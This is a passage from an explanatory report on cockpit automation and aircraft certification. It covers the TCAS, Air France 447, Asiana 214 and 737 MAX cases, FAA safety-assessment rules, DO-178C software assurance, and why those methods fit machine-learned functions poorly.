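TCAS itself worked. Its designers assumed that a pilot would reach a climb of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. At that rate the Tupolev would have gained about 775 feet in the remaining 31 seconds while the Boeing descended, and the aircraft would have missed each other by a wide margin.

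The Tupolev's manual called the controller's instructions the most important tool and TCAS an additional one, so the accident can't be put down simply to a crew that trusted automation too little. The manufacturer's guide also described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, while the Boeing operator's manual clearly told crews to follow the advisory. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), lists the contradictory rules among the causes, along with the controller's late reaction and the Zurich centre's practice of leaving one person on duty at night. Each crew did roughly what its own documents said, but TCAS was designed on the assumption that both crews would follow its advisories.

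Pilots can also learn from experience to distrust a warning. Suppose a danger arises once in 100,000 flights, and an alarm detects it 99 per cent of the time but also goes off falsely on one flight in 1,000. In 100,000 flights there will be about 100 false alarms and one real one. A pilot who assumes the alarm is false will nearly always be right, even though the alarm rarely misses the danger. Designers can reduce false alarms by making the alarm less sensitive, but then it will miss more real dangers or warn later.

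### Air France 447, 2009

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the normal protection against a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died.

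AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators' finding of "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The stall alarm was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer treated the data as invalid, and it started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action.

Many people took the accident as evidence that pilots were forgetting how to fly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation, and a second pilot carried out orders but offered no advice. Their handling of the controls was a little rusty but mostly sound. They did much worse at navigating without the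 flight management computer. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

The experimenters also introduced three instrument failures after secretly switching off the alerts that would normally identify them. These are the numbers of pilots, out of 16:

| Failure | Remarked on it | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Went off altitude or heading, or neared a stall |
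| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The airspeed failure resembled the one on Flight 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots got slow enough to set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, and eight set it off at least four times. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. The test was hard because none had a reliable airspeed reading to check.

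The study is weaker evidence that automation caused these problems, because it did not test the same pilots years earlier or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off the stick shaker more often (0.76). This fits the idea that pilots lose the skill when they stop following what the automation is doing, though some people may simply be less attentive with or without automation. Pilots whose airline training included practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, possibly because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

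### Asiana 214, 2013

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco in clear weather. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode called flight level change to descend faster. The selected altitude was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb. He disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers to idle. The autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to hold a speed, then changed to a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controlled speed. Neither the two pilots at the controls nor the third pilot observing noticed the change.

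At 500 feet the speed was correct but falling, the engines were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of 700. Under the airline's procedures, the crew should have abandoned the approach. They recognised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not start to climb away until they were below 100 feet, too late for engine thrust to prevent the aircraft from striking a seawall. Three passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured.

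This was mode confusion, in which a pilot thinks the automation is doing one thing while it is in a mode that does another. The NTSB faulted the crew's flying and monitoring, the complexity of the system, and how Boeing's documents and Asiana's training explained it. Christopher Hart, the board's acting chairman, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) reported. He added that automation had made aviation safer.

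PARC/CAST found that airlines had only partly succeeded in preventing mode confusion by having pilots call out each mode change. Crews could call out every mode correctly and still be surprised by what the aircraft did next. Crews who avoided trouble had usually worked out beforehand what a mode would do.

The decision to continue the approach was also common. In the observed flights, crews abandoned only 3 per cent of unstable approaches. They landed within all limits in 87 per cent and landed safely but exceeded some limit in the other 10 per cent, so a pilot could continue unstable approaches for years without seeing a bad result.

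### Following a wrong cue

Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of looking for other evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the pilot misses a problem because the automation didn't report it. In a commission error, the pilot acts on a false report even though other instruments contradict it.

In the 1998 study *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots experienced with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. Trying to make some of the pilots feel more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers made that comparison after the experiment, and it may reflect other differences between the pilots. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming cues that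 had not been there, so an investigator can't rely entirely on a pilot's own account of what they checked.

In a related experiment, 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the students using only the instruments responded correctly far more often than those whose aid was wrong or silent. These students were not airline pilots, but the professionals in the earlier experiment were prone to the same errors.

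Experience gives pilots a reason to skip cross-checks. If a tool gives bad advice once in 1,000 flights and a pilot flies 400 times a year, the pilot will meet bad advice about once in two and a half years. All the other checks will confirm that the tool was right. PARC/CAST found that crews often skipped cross-checks in ordinary flying, and that doing so was rarely linked to any harm to the flight path. One airline called the result a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train its pilots to be more suspicious.

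These experiments tested conventional aids. A learned model might make fewer but stranger errors, so the experiments can guide what to test for but can't be used to estimate how often pilots would follow the model's bad advice.

### Errors added and errors removed

PARC/CAST also reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 voluntary incident reports. Investigators had cited manual handling errors in more than 60 per cent of the accidents and mode selection errors in 27 per cent. In about a quarter, pilots had been overconfident in the automation. Some accidents fall into more than one of these categories. The group chose accidents that involved control of the flight path, so the percentages don't apply to accidents in general. The sample also excludes flights on which automation prevented an accident, so it can't show whether automation does more good than harm.

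The number of errors is in any case the wrong thing to compare. What matters is how many get past the crew:

uncaught errors = number of errors × share the crew misses

Suppose a new tool prevents ten data-entry errors per 100,000 flights, and crews miss 1 per cent of such errors. The tool then prevents 0.1 uncaught errors. If it also introduces one plausible but wrong recommendation per 100,000 flights, and crews miss half of those, it adds 0.5 uncaught errors. If the errors are equally serious, the tool makes flying more dangerous even though it removes ten times as many errors as it introduces.

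The cockpit automation already in service is probably a net benefit, given the very low accident rate, and few people in the industry, if any, want to remove autopilots or terrain warnings. But this record doesn't show that a new device will be safe. Automation acting on one faulty sensor contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, although the fleet's general record was excellent.

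### What the rules require of a design

Since 2013 an FAA rule for airliner designs, 14 CFR 25.1302, has covered the equipment that pilots use from their seats. In outline, it requires that:

- the crew have the controls and information they need for their tasks;
- these be clear, accessible and usable, and let the crew see the effects of their own actions;
- the equipment behave predictably, and let the crew intervene when necessary;
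- the equipment help the crew, as far as practicable, to manage the errors that can reasonably be expected in service.

The last requirement does not cover sabotage or poor skill at flying by hand. The FAA's accompanying guidance, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), aims to reduce errors that the design encourages and to help crews detect and manage the rest. When it made the rule, the FAA acknowledged that cockpit design can affect how often crews make errors and what happens afterwards, so an applicant can't blame every wrong button press on the pilot.

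The 777 is older than the rule, but its autothrottle illustrates what the rule requires. The display showed the change to HOLD, but an evaluator would have to judge whether a busy pilot would notice the word and know that the autothrottle would no longer add thrust if the plane slowed.

The FAA's *Controls for Flightdeck Systems*, a draft published in 2026, applies similar thinking to touchscreens and voice commands. It observes that a speech system can recognise 93 per cent of words but carry out only 65 per cent of commands correctly. The two figures are less contradictory than they look. If a command has six words and the system has to get each of them right:

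0.93⁶ ≈ 0.65

The draft recommends the command figure because it reflects what the pilot experiences. It sets no minimum, but says that a low success rate would limit a system to less critical functions. Pilots should be able to see quickly whether the system understood them and correct it if it did not. A manual control should also be available and take precedence. For touchscreens, the draft calls for something to steady the pilot's hand and for gestures that work in turbulence. *FAA Updates Cockpit-Control Guidance for Touchscreens, Voice Commands* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments were due by 24 September and that equipment already approved would not have to change.

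A pilot can catch a misheard command fairly easily by comparing what they said with what appears on the screen. A mistaken recommendation, such as which airport to divert to, can be harder to catch because the pilot may not know the right answer. Even a perfectly clear display doesn't make that kind of mistake easier to see.

### When an explanation helps

An explanation is most useful when the pilot can check part of it against another source. In December 2005, a Southwest Boeing 737 ran off the end of a runway at Chicago Midway. PARC/CAST reports that the pilots had used a laptop to calculate the landing distance and were not fully aware of the assumptions behind the calculation. The NTSB later recommended that such devices display their critical assumptions automatically. A pilot who sees "tailwind 5 knots" beside a landing distance can compare it with the wind the tower has just reported.

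If a cockpit screen said "runway suitable, confidence 96 per cent", the pilot would have a reason to trust the answer but no way to test it. A detailed explanation may not help the pilot test the advice either, if both come from the same wrong data. A manufacturer told PARC/CAST that it worried about this with synthetic vision, which draws a realistic picture of the terrain from a database. People tend to notice what confirms a conclusion they have already reached, and a convincing picture gives them plenty of apparent confirmation. The ACT ARC, which advises the FAA on airline training, has warned that complex information systems make it harder for pilots to notice when data are late, incomplete or degraded.

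To tell whether an explanation helps, experimenters have to give pilots some wrong advice and compare how often they accept it with how often they accept good advice. Here are some invented results:

| | Accept correct advice | Accept wrong advice | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Persuasive explanation | 97% | 75% | 22 points |
| Checkable explanation | 94% | 30% | 64 points |

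If researchers only asked pilots how much they trusted the tool or how often they agreed with it, the persuasive explanation might well rank first.

How useful an explanation is in the cockpit depends on how long the pilot has to read it. A pilot has only a few seconds to respond to a TCAS advisory, and reading the reasons for it would use them up. The explanation for warnings like this belongs in training and manuals, where the Tupolev's crew needed it. During a diversion over the ocean, the pilot may have several minutes to read one. When the time available is somewhere between these, a short preview of what the automation will do next is probably more useful than an account of why, since PARC/CAST found that anticipation was what protected crews from mode confusion.

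### What a safety case may assume the pilot will catch

A safety case can reasonably count on the crew when the fault is obvious, a reliable second source shows the right value, and the crew has practised the response and has time to carry it out. An autopilot that disconnects with a loud alarm in level cruise usually meets these conditions. On Flight 447 the disconnection was also obvious, but the crew had no reliable airspeed reading and didn't respond correctly.

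A safety case has to measure how many crews correct a fault before it does harm, not just how many notice or diagnose it. All 16 pilots in Casner's study mentioned the lagging altimeter, and 13 diagnosed it, but only four stayed within 300 feet of their assigned altitude. If a 300-foot deviation were dangerous, a case that counted the 13 diagnoses as successes would overstate how safely the pilots handled the fault.

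Small trials also can't show that pilots almost never miss something. If all 16 had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been about 17 per cent, because 0.83¹⁶ is about 0.05, the usual threshold for ruling a rate out. And pilots who know that a test concerns bad advice will look harder for it than they would on a routine flight.

A second pilot is an imperfect check on the first because both read the same displays, had the same training and may be equally tired. Two pilots who each miss a fault one time in ten will both miss it one time in 100 if their errors are independent, and more often if the errors share a cause. Three people in the Asiana cockpit missed the same change of mode. Flying airliners with a smaller crew, as some have proposed, would remove this check.

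The approval process already relies on pilots to catch some known faults. PARC/CAST gives the example of holding patterns, the oval paths that aircraft fly while waiting. Flight management systems store some of these incorrectly, and pilots are supposed to check them against a chart, but the correct details may be on a different chart from the one they are using. A safety case that depended on this check would need to show that crews have the correct chart, and how often they notice the difference in time to turn in the correct direction.

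## How an aircraft system is shown to be safe: hazards, failure rates and assurance levels

How far a safety case can rely on the crew depends partly on what happens if they miss a fault. American manufacturers have to work this out for almost every system on an airliner under 14 CFR 25.1309, the general safety rule for aircraft equipment. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular, describes an accepted way to comply. Applicants usually follow roughly these steps:

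1. List the system's functions.
2. For each function, work out what would happen if the aircraft lost it, and what would happen if it kept working but did the wrong thing.
3. Grade each result by severity.
4. Look up how often the rule allows a result of that severity.
5. Design the system to stay within that limit.
6. Verify by analysis and test that the finished system does so.

Engineers call the first three steps a functional hazard assessment. They start it early in the design and should update it whenever the design changes.

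### Grading the failure conditions

A failure condition is the effect on the aircraft and its occupants of losing a function or having it go wrong. The FAA uses five grades:

| Grade | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
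| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

A limit of 10⁻⁵ means once in 100,000 flight hours, averaged over all aircraft of the type. Applicants don't have to calculate a figure for minor conditions.

The same equipment can have failure conditions of different severity. A radio altimeter measures height above the ground, and during an automatic landing the autopilot uses that height to time raising the nose before touchdown. If the altimeter stops working in cruise, the crew can plan a different kind of landing, which is probably a minor condition. If it stops just before touchdown in fog and an alarm sounds, the crew has to climb away at short notice, which might be major. If it gives a wrong height in fog and nobody notices, the aircraft could fly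 into the runway, which is catastrophic. The applicant usually can't lower the calculated probability of this last condition by arguing that fog is rare, because the FAA normally expects the calculation to assume fog if the aircraft's design allows it to land in fog.

Complicated equipment can still have simple failure conditions. The FAA's example is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind. Its software may be complex, but the system can fail only by giving a false alert, misleading information or no prediction.

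### Where one in a billion comes from

The catastrophic limit goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

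The assumption of 100 conditions was a convenience, since adding up the real probabilities for every aircraft would have taken too much work. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 90,000 hours, or 90 million hours altogether. One catastrophic condition exactly at the limit would be expected to occur 0.09 times in those hours, so a hundred of them would cause nine accidents. Modern airliners do much better than that, presumably because most conditions fall well below their limits. The FAA describes the numbers as aids to judgement, not goals for accident rates.

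No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition either, however unlikely that failure seems. This rule protects against mistakes in the estimates, because an engineer who has calculated that a part will break once in ten billion hours may have overlooked a way for it to break. The FAA makes a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable person would agree simply would not happen, but applicants cannot use probabilities to make that case.

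Applicants can sometimes count the rarity of an outside event in their safety calculations, but this can make an unreliable system appear acceptable. The FAA's accepted figure for a cargo fire is 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. On that figure alone, a fire-protection system that was out of order 3 per cent of the time would meet the catastrophic limit, since 0.03 × 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ is about 10⁻⁹. Under the guidance, any single failure that disables such a system should therefore meet at least the limit for a major condition.

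### A small fault tree

A fault tree starts with the unwanted event and works down to the failures that could cause it. Suppose the autopilot lands using altimeter A. A comparator checks A against altimeter B, and disconnects the autopilot with an alarm if the two disagree. A wrong height can then go unnoticed in two ways:

unnoticed wrong height = (A and B both wrong) or (A wrong and comparator dead)

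If failures are independent, engineers multiply the probabilities joined by "and", and for small numbers they can add those joined by "or". Say that each altimeter fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and the flight lasts one hour:

both altimeters fail = 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

That rate is a tenth of the limit for catastrophic failures. The estimate is slightly pessimistic, because two failed altimeters would often show different heights, which the comparator would detect.

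But suppose that 1 per cent of failures affect both altimeters at once, for example through radio interference or the same mistake in manufacture:

both altimeters fail ≈ 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁷

The design now exceeds the limit by a factor of 100, although each altimeter is no less reliable than before. It would meet the 10⁻⁹ limit only if no more than about one altimeter failure in 11,000 affected both. A third altimeter of the same kind would not help if the same cause disabled all three.

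Much of the work is therefore checking for shared causes of failure. Engineers go through the aircraft zone by zone, asking what a single leak or chafed cable could damage. They consider outside events such as lightning, bird strikes and burst tyres, and look for power supplies, software or maintenance procedures that supposedly independent parts share. If the applicant can't show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts the set as a single failure, so a design with a shared cause can break the ban on single failures as well as the numerical limit.

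The comparator's drawback is that the autopilot disconnects if either altimeter fails, which happens at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The limit for a major condition is 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the FAA may accept a result within a factor of two, so this design just passes. With only one altimeter, the autopilot would disconnect half as often but could follow a wrong height without warning.

### Hidden failures and the 2024 rule

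The other way to get an unnoticed wrong height involves a comparator that has already failed. Nobody may discover this until a mechanic tests it. If the comparator fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it is dead rises to about 10⁻³ by the end of the interval:

A wrong and comparator dead = 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸

That is ten times too frequent. Testing every 100 hours would reduce it to 10⁻⁹, and a comparator that tested itself before each landing would reduce it further.

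Hidden failures are the main subject of the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the revision of 25.1309 that took effect on 26 September 2024. The previous criteria dated from 1970. The FAA acknowledged that its rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure could combine with one other failure to cause a disaster. Designers must now eliminate significant hidden failures where practical, and otherwise keep them from lasting long. If two failures together would be catastrophic, and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the applicant must show that:

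- adding more protection is impractical;
- once a hidden failure has occurred, the remaining risk of catastrophe is still no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour;
- the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

A worked example in the circular shows why the usual limit was not enough. One part has a 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of failing during a flight, and a second part has a 4 × 10⁻³ chance of having already failed unnoticed. The chance of both failures is 10⁻⁹, which meets the usual limit. The design fails the new test because about four aircraft in every 1,000 could be flying with the second part already broken, one failure away from disaster. Checking that part every 250 hours instead of every 1,000 would reduce the chance of a hidden failure to 1 in 1,000.

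The FAA first proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 limit to every significant hidden failure. Garmin, the avionics maker, objected that the limit would apply even where four or five failures had to coincide. The FAA moved the broader limit into its guidance, as one way to comply. The revision also added the hazardous grade and the ban on single failures to the text of the American rule, and brought the rule close to its European counterpart, which had included limits on hidden failures since January 2020. The revised rule applies to new designs and does not require airlines to modify aircraft already in service.

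### Why software has no failure rate

Unlike an altimeter, which can break after years of use, software doesn't wear out. Any mistake in it is present from the first flight and appears whenever certain inputs trigger it. Two computers running the same program on the same inputs will make the same mistake together, so their failure rates can't be multiplied as if they were independent. The FAA therefore distinguishes errors from failures. A mistake in a requirement, design or program is an error, which may cause a failure but isn't counted as one.

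Testing every possible input is rarely practical. A program that reads just two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible input combinations. Checking them all at a million tests per second would take nearly 600,000 years, even if the program kept no data from earlier inputs. Statistical testing is also limited when the target is one failure in a billion hours.

Manufacturers instead follow development assurance, a demanding process intended to find and correct mistakes. The severity of the worst failure condition determines the development assurance level (DAL), from A for catastrophic to E for no safety effect. The Air Current, an aviation news publication, notes that levels are assigned to functions as well as to the hardware and software items that perform them. If two separately developed parts would both have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe, the applicant may be able to develop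 both to level B, or one to A and the other to C, rather than both to A.

### What the standards ask for

Three industry standards cover most of this work. Their numbers are awkward, but they turn up constantly in discussions of certification.

ARP4754B covers the development of the whole aircraft and its systems. Engineers write requirements for the aircraft, divide them among its systems, and then among items of hardware and software. They must check that the requirements are correct and complete (validation) and that the finished system meets them (verification). SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds 42 pages of practical advice, so some parts of the standard were evidently hard to apply.

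ARP4761A covers the safety analysis that runs alongside development. It explains how to do the functional hazard assessment, test a proposed design against the limits with fault trees, look for common causes of failure, and repeat the assessment on the finished design. The results become new requirements in the development process that ARP4754B describes. In the altimeter example, the analysis would add a requirement to test the comparator every 100 hours.

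DO-178C covers software. It sets objectives for planning, writing, reviewing, testing and controlling changes to the code, and the number depends on the level. For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking:

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | With an independent check | What tests must exercise in the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and the separate effect of each condition |
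| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

The number of objectives drops most between levels C and D, because level D does not require close examination of the detailed design and source code. Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but level A requires many more independent checks.

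Requirements tracing links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Engineers can follow the links from the requirements to the code to see whether the programmers left anything out. They can also work back from the code to find parts that no requirement calls for, which might do something unexpected in flight.

Structural coverage measures which parts of the code the tests have run. Testers write the tests from the requirements and then look for code that the tests did not run. If they find any, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

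The stricter kinds of coverage can expose mistakes that the weaker ones miss. Suppose the autopilot should raise the nose only if the aircraft is below 50 feet *and* the landing gear is down, but the programmer has typed "or" by mistake:

| Test | Below 50 feet | Gear down | Correct result | Result with the mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Raise nose | Raise nose |
| 2 | No | No | Do nothing | Do nothing |
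| 3 | No | Yes | Do nothing | Raise nose |
| 4 | Yes | No | Do nothing | Raise nose |

Test 1 runs the statement, which is enough for level C. Tests 1 and 2 produce both outcomes, which is enough for level B, but the faulty program passes both tests. Level A requires evidence that each condition can change the result by itself, so the testers need tests 1, 3 and 4, which reveal the mistake. With ten conditions, this can take as few as 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

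Meeting all 71 of DO-178C's objectives does not produce a failure rate, and nobody has shown that it keeps the chance of a catastrophic software error below one in a billion hours. The case for DO-178C is that its checks catch known kinds of mistakes and that software written under it has a good record in service. The checks are much better at finding code that departs from its requirements than at finding requirements that are wrong. Coverage, like tracing, is a poor fit for machine learning, because a single test may use nearly all the numbers in a trained model.

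### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS operated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor measured too large an angle between the wing and the airflow. If the pilots used their trim switches to bring the nose back up and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again after five seconds.

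Boeing's hazard assessment considered what would happen if MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down as far as it could. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing graded this hazard as major in normal flight. The rules allow a single failure to cause a major condition, and MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If Boeing had graded the hazard as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled out that design.

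The grade depended on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and would immediately trim away the extra force on the controls and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. That procedure includes moving two switches to cut off the stabiliser's electric motor.

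Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator that reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the faulty sensor that might cause it. In flight, a faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator therefore had a much simpler problem to diagnose.

Three crews met the real one:

- On the flight before the first crash, a Lion Air crew eventually used the cutoff switches and flew on to their destination, trimming by hand.
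- On 29 October 2018, another crew in the same aircraft repeatedly countered MCAS with the trim switches. It activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and they did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people aboard died.
- On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently used the cutoff switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. Flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutoff position about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

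The crew on the first of these flights showed that the response Boeing expected was possible, but even they did not begin the procedure immediately. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said the crews in the two accidents "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would", the Flight Safety Foundation reported.

As an invented example, suppose a sensor fault sets off MCAS once in 100,000 hours and one crew in ten fails to recover. That would cause a fatal accident once in a million hours, 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. The calculation Boeing needed for a major condition would not reveal this, because it covers only the sensor fault and assumes the crew deals with the rest. A lower grade also requires less analysis, so if the grade is too low, later steps are less likely to find the mistake.

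MCAS originally worked only at higher speeds, but in March 2016, during development, Boeing decided to extend it to lower ones. Pilots then reassessed the hazard in a simulator, and Boeing kept the same hazard grade. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators and NASA experts, criticised the wider process in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as the design changed, and had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function.

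The FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. The panel thought this could be safe with proper oversight, but found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. There were also signs of undue pressure on the employees. Boeing had left MCAS out of the crew's operating manual, so the FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of it. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the panel concluded Boeing had withheld important information from pilots and regulators.

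Boeing's assumptions about pilots were nevertheless consistent with FAA guidance, and the company used them for its other aircraft too. Better disclosure by Boeing would not have corrected those assumptions. The NTSB warned in 2019 that manufacturers were still using the same process for new designs.

### What changed after the crashes

In its review of Boeing's redesign, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second. The new MCAS compares both sensors and does not operate if they disagree significantly. It acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls.

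The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA more about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve each of the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and the Act bars their managers from interfering with that work. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended to aircraft manufacturers the requirement to have a formal process for finding hazards and checking that their remedies work, as the international panel had suggested in 2019.

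The most relevant change to the method is in the 2024 circular, which carries out an instruction in the Act about failure modes and pilot response times. Under the circular, an applicant whose analysis relies on the crew should verify that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. The applicant should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. These checks could have exposed the weakness in the MCAS assessment. The new wording of 25.1309 alone would probably not have done so, because a single sensor is still acceptable if the applicant classifies the failure condition as major.

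The circular still leaves much to judgement. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the applicant may assume the crew will respond successfully. Experiments such as Casner's measure how often crews fail, but they test too few pilots to give a reliable rate.

Opinion on the reforms is divided. The pilots' union ALPA supported the FAA's work on the instruction about pilot response, according to the agency's account of comments on the 2024 rule. Many relatives of the victims and some former Boeing employees think the FAA still leaves too much to the manufacturer. Before the Act passed, the House Transportation Committee had made delegation and conflicts of interest a major theme of its investigation.

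Experts appointed under the Act made a more specific criticism in February 2024, the month after a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. They found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. They thought Boeing had made it harder for managers to interfere with employees working on the FAA's behalf, but that those employees could still face retaliation through decisions about pay or furloughs.

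## Assuring a function that was learned from data

DO-178C works because people write both the requirements and the code, so an engineer can check the code against the requirements. The program that carries out a neural network's arithmetic is ordinary software, and DO-178C suits it well enough. But the standard has no method for checking the numbers used in that arithmetic, which come from training and largely determine what the network does.

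### What goes wrong with the usual checks

Suppose a company wants a camera system that spots other aircraft and points them out to the pilots. Engineers can write the requirement "detect aircraft within 3 nautical miles", but not a rule for telling an aircraft from a bird or a smudge on the lens using a million pixel values. Instead, they train a neural network on labelled images, which specify most of the intended behaviour. If the images only show aircraft against blue sky, the network may learn to find dark shapes on blue and miss an aircraft with a city behind it. This gap in the data amounts to a missing requirement, and reviewing the written requirements won't reveal it.

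Tracing fails next. Take the earlier autopilot example, which should raise the nose only if the aircraft is below 50 feet *and* the landing gear is down. A single artificial neuron can do this. Let *a* be 1 if the aircraft is below 50 feet and *g* be 1 if the gear is down, and otherwise let each be 0:

raise the nose if a + g − 1.5 > 0

If training had produced 0.5 instead of 1.5, either condition alone would be enough, which is the same "or" mistake that the level A tests caught. This time the mistake is in a number, and the code is identical in the correct and faulty versions. The purpose of the 1.5 is easy to work out in this example. In a network with a million such numbers, hardly any have a meaning on their own, so engineers can't link them to requirements or identify the ones that no requirement calls for.

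Structural coverage is also much less useful for a neural network. A program typically calculates all the neurons with the same few lines of code, repeated in a loop, which compute a sum for each neuron and check whether it is above zero. One image runs the loop thousands of times, and the sum will usually be above zero for some neurons and below it for others. A single test can therefore run every statement and produce both outcomes of the decision, which is enough even for level A because the decision has only one condition. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) also notes that one test case can give 100 per cent coverage. That test reveals almost nothing about how the network handles the next image.

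The industry set out these problems in two studies. One, *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), came from the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research consortium whose project team included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA. The team found a great deal of research on machine learning but very little on assuring its safety. It attributed the difficulty of assurance partly to the lack of explicitly specified behaviour, and recommended managing the data properly and checking the system at every stage of development. It expected the first airliner uses to be models that stop learning before they enter service.

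SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021) compared the existing standards for software, hardware and whole systems with a typical machine-learning project, and outlined what a new standard would need. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, it concluded that the traditional methods were not sufficient on their own. Because this was a comparison of documents and methods rather than an experiment, it is good evidence of a gap in the standards but much weaker evidence about what would fill it.

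### Learning assurance and the W

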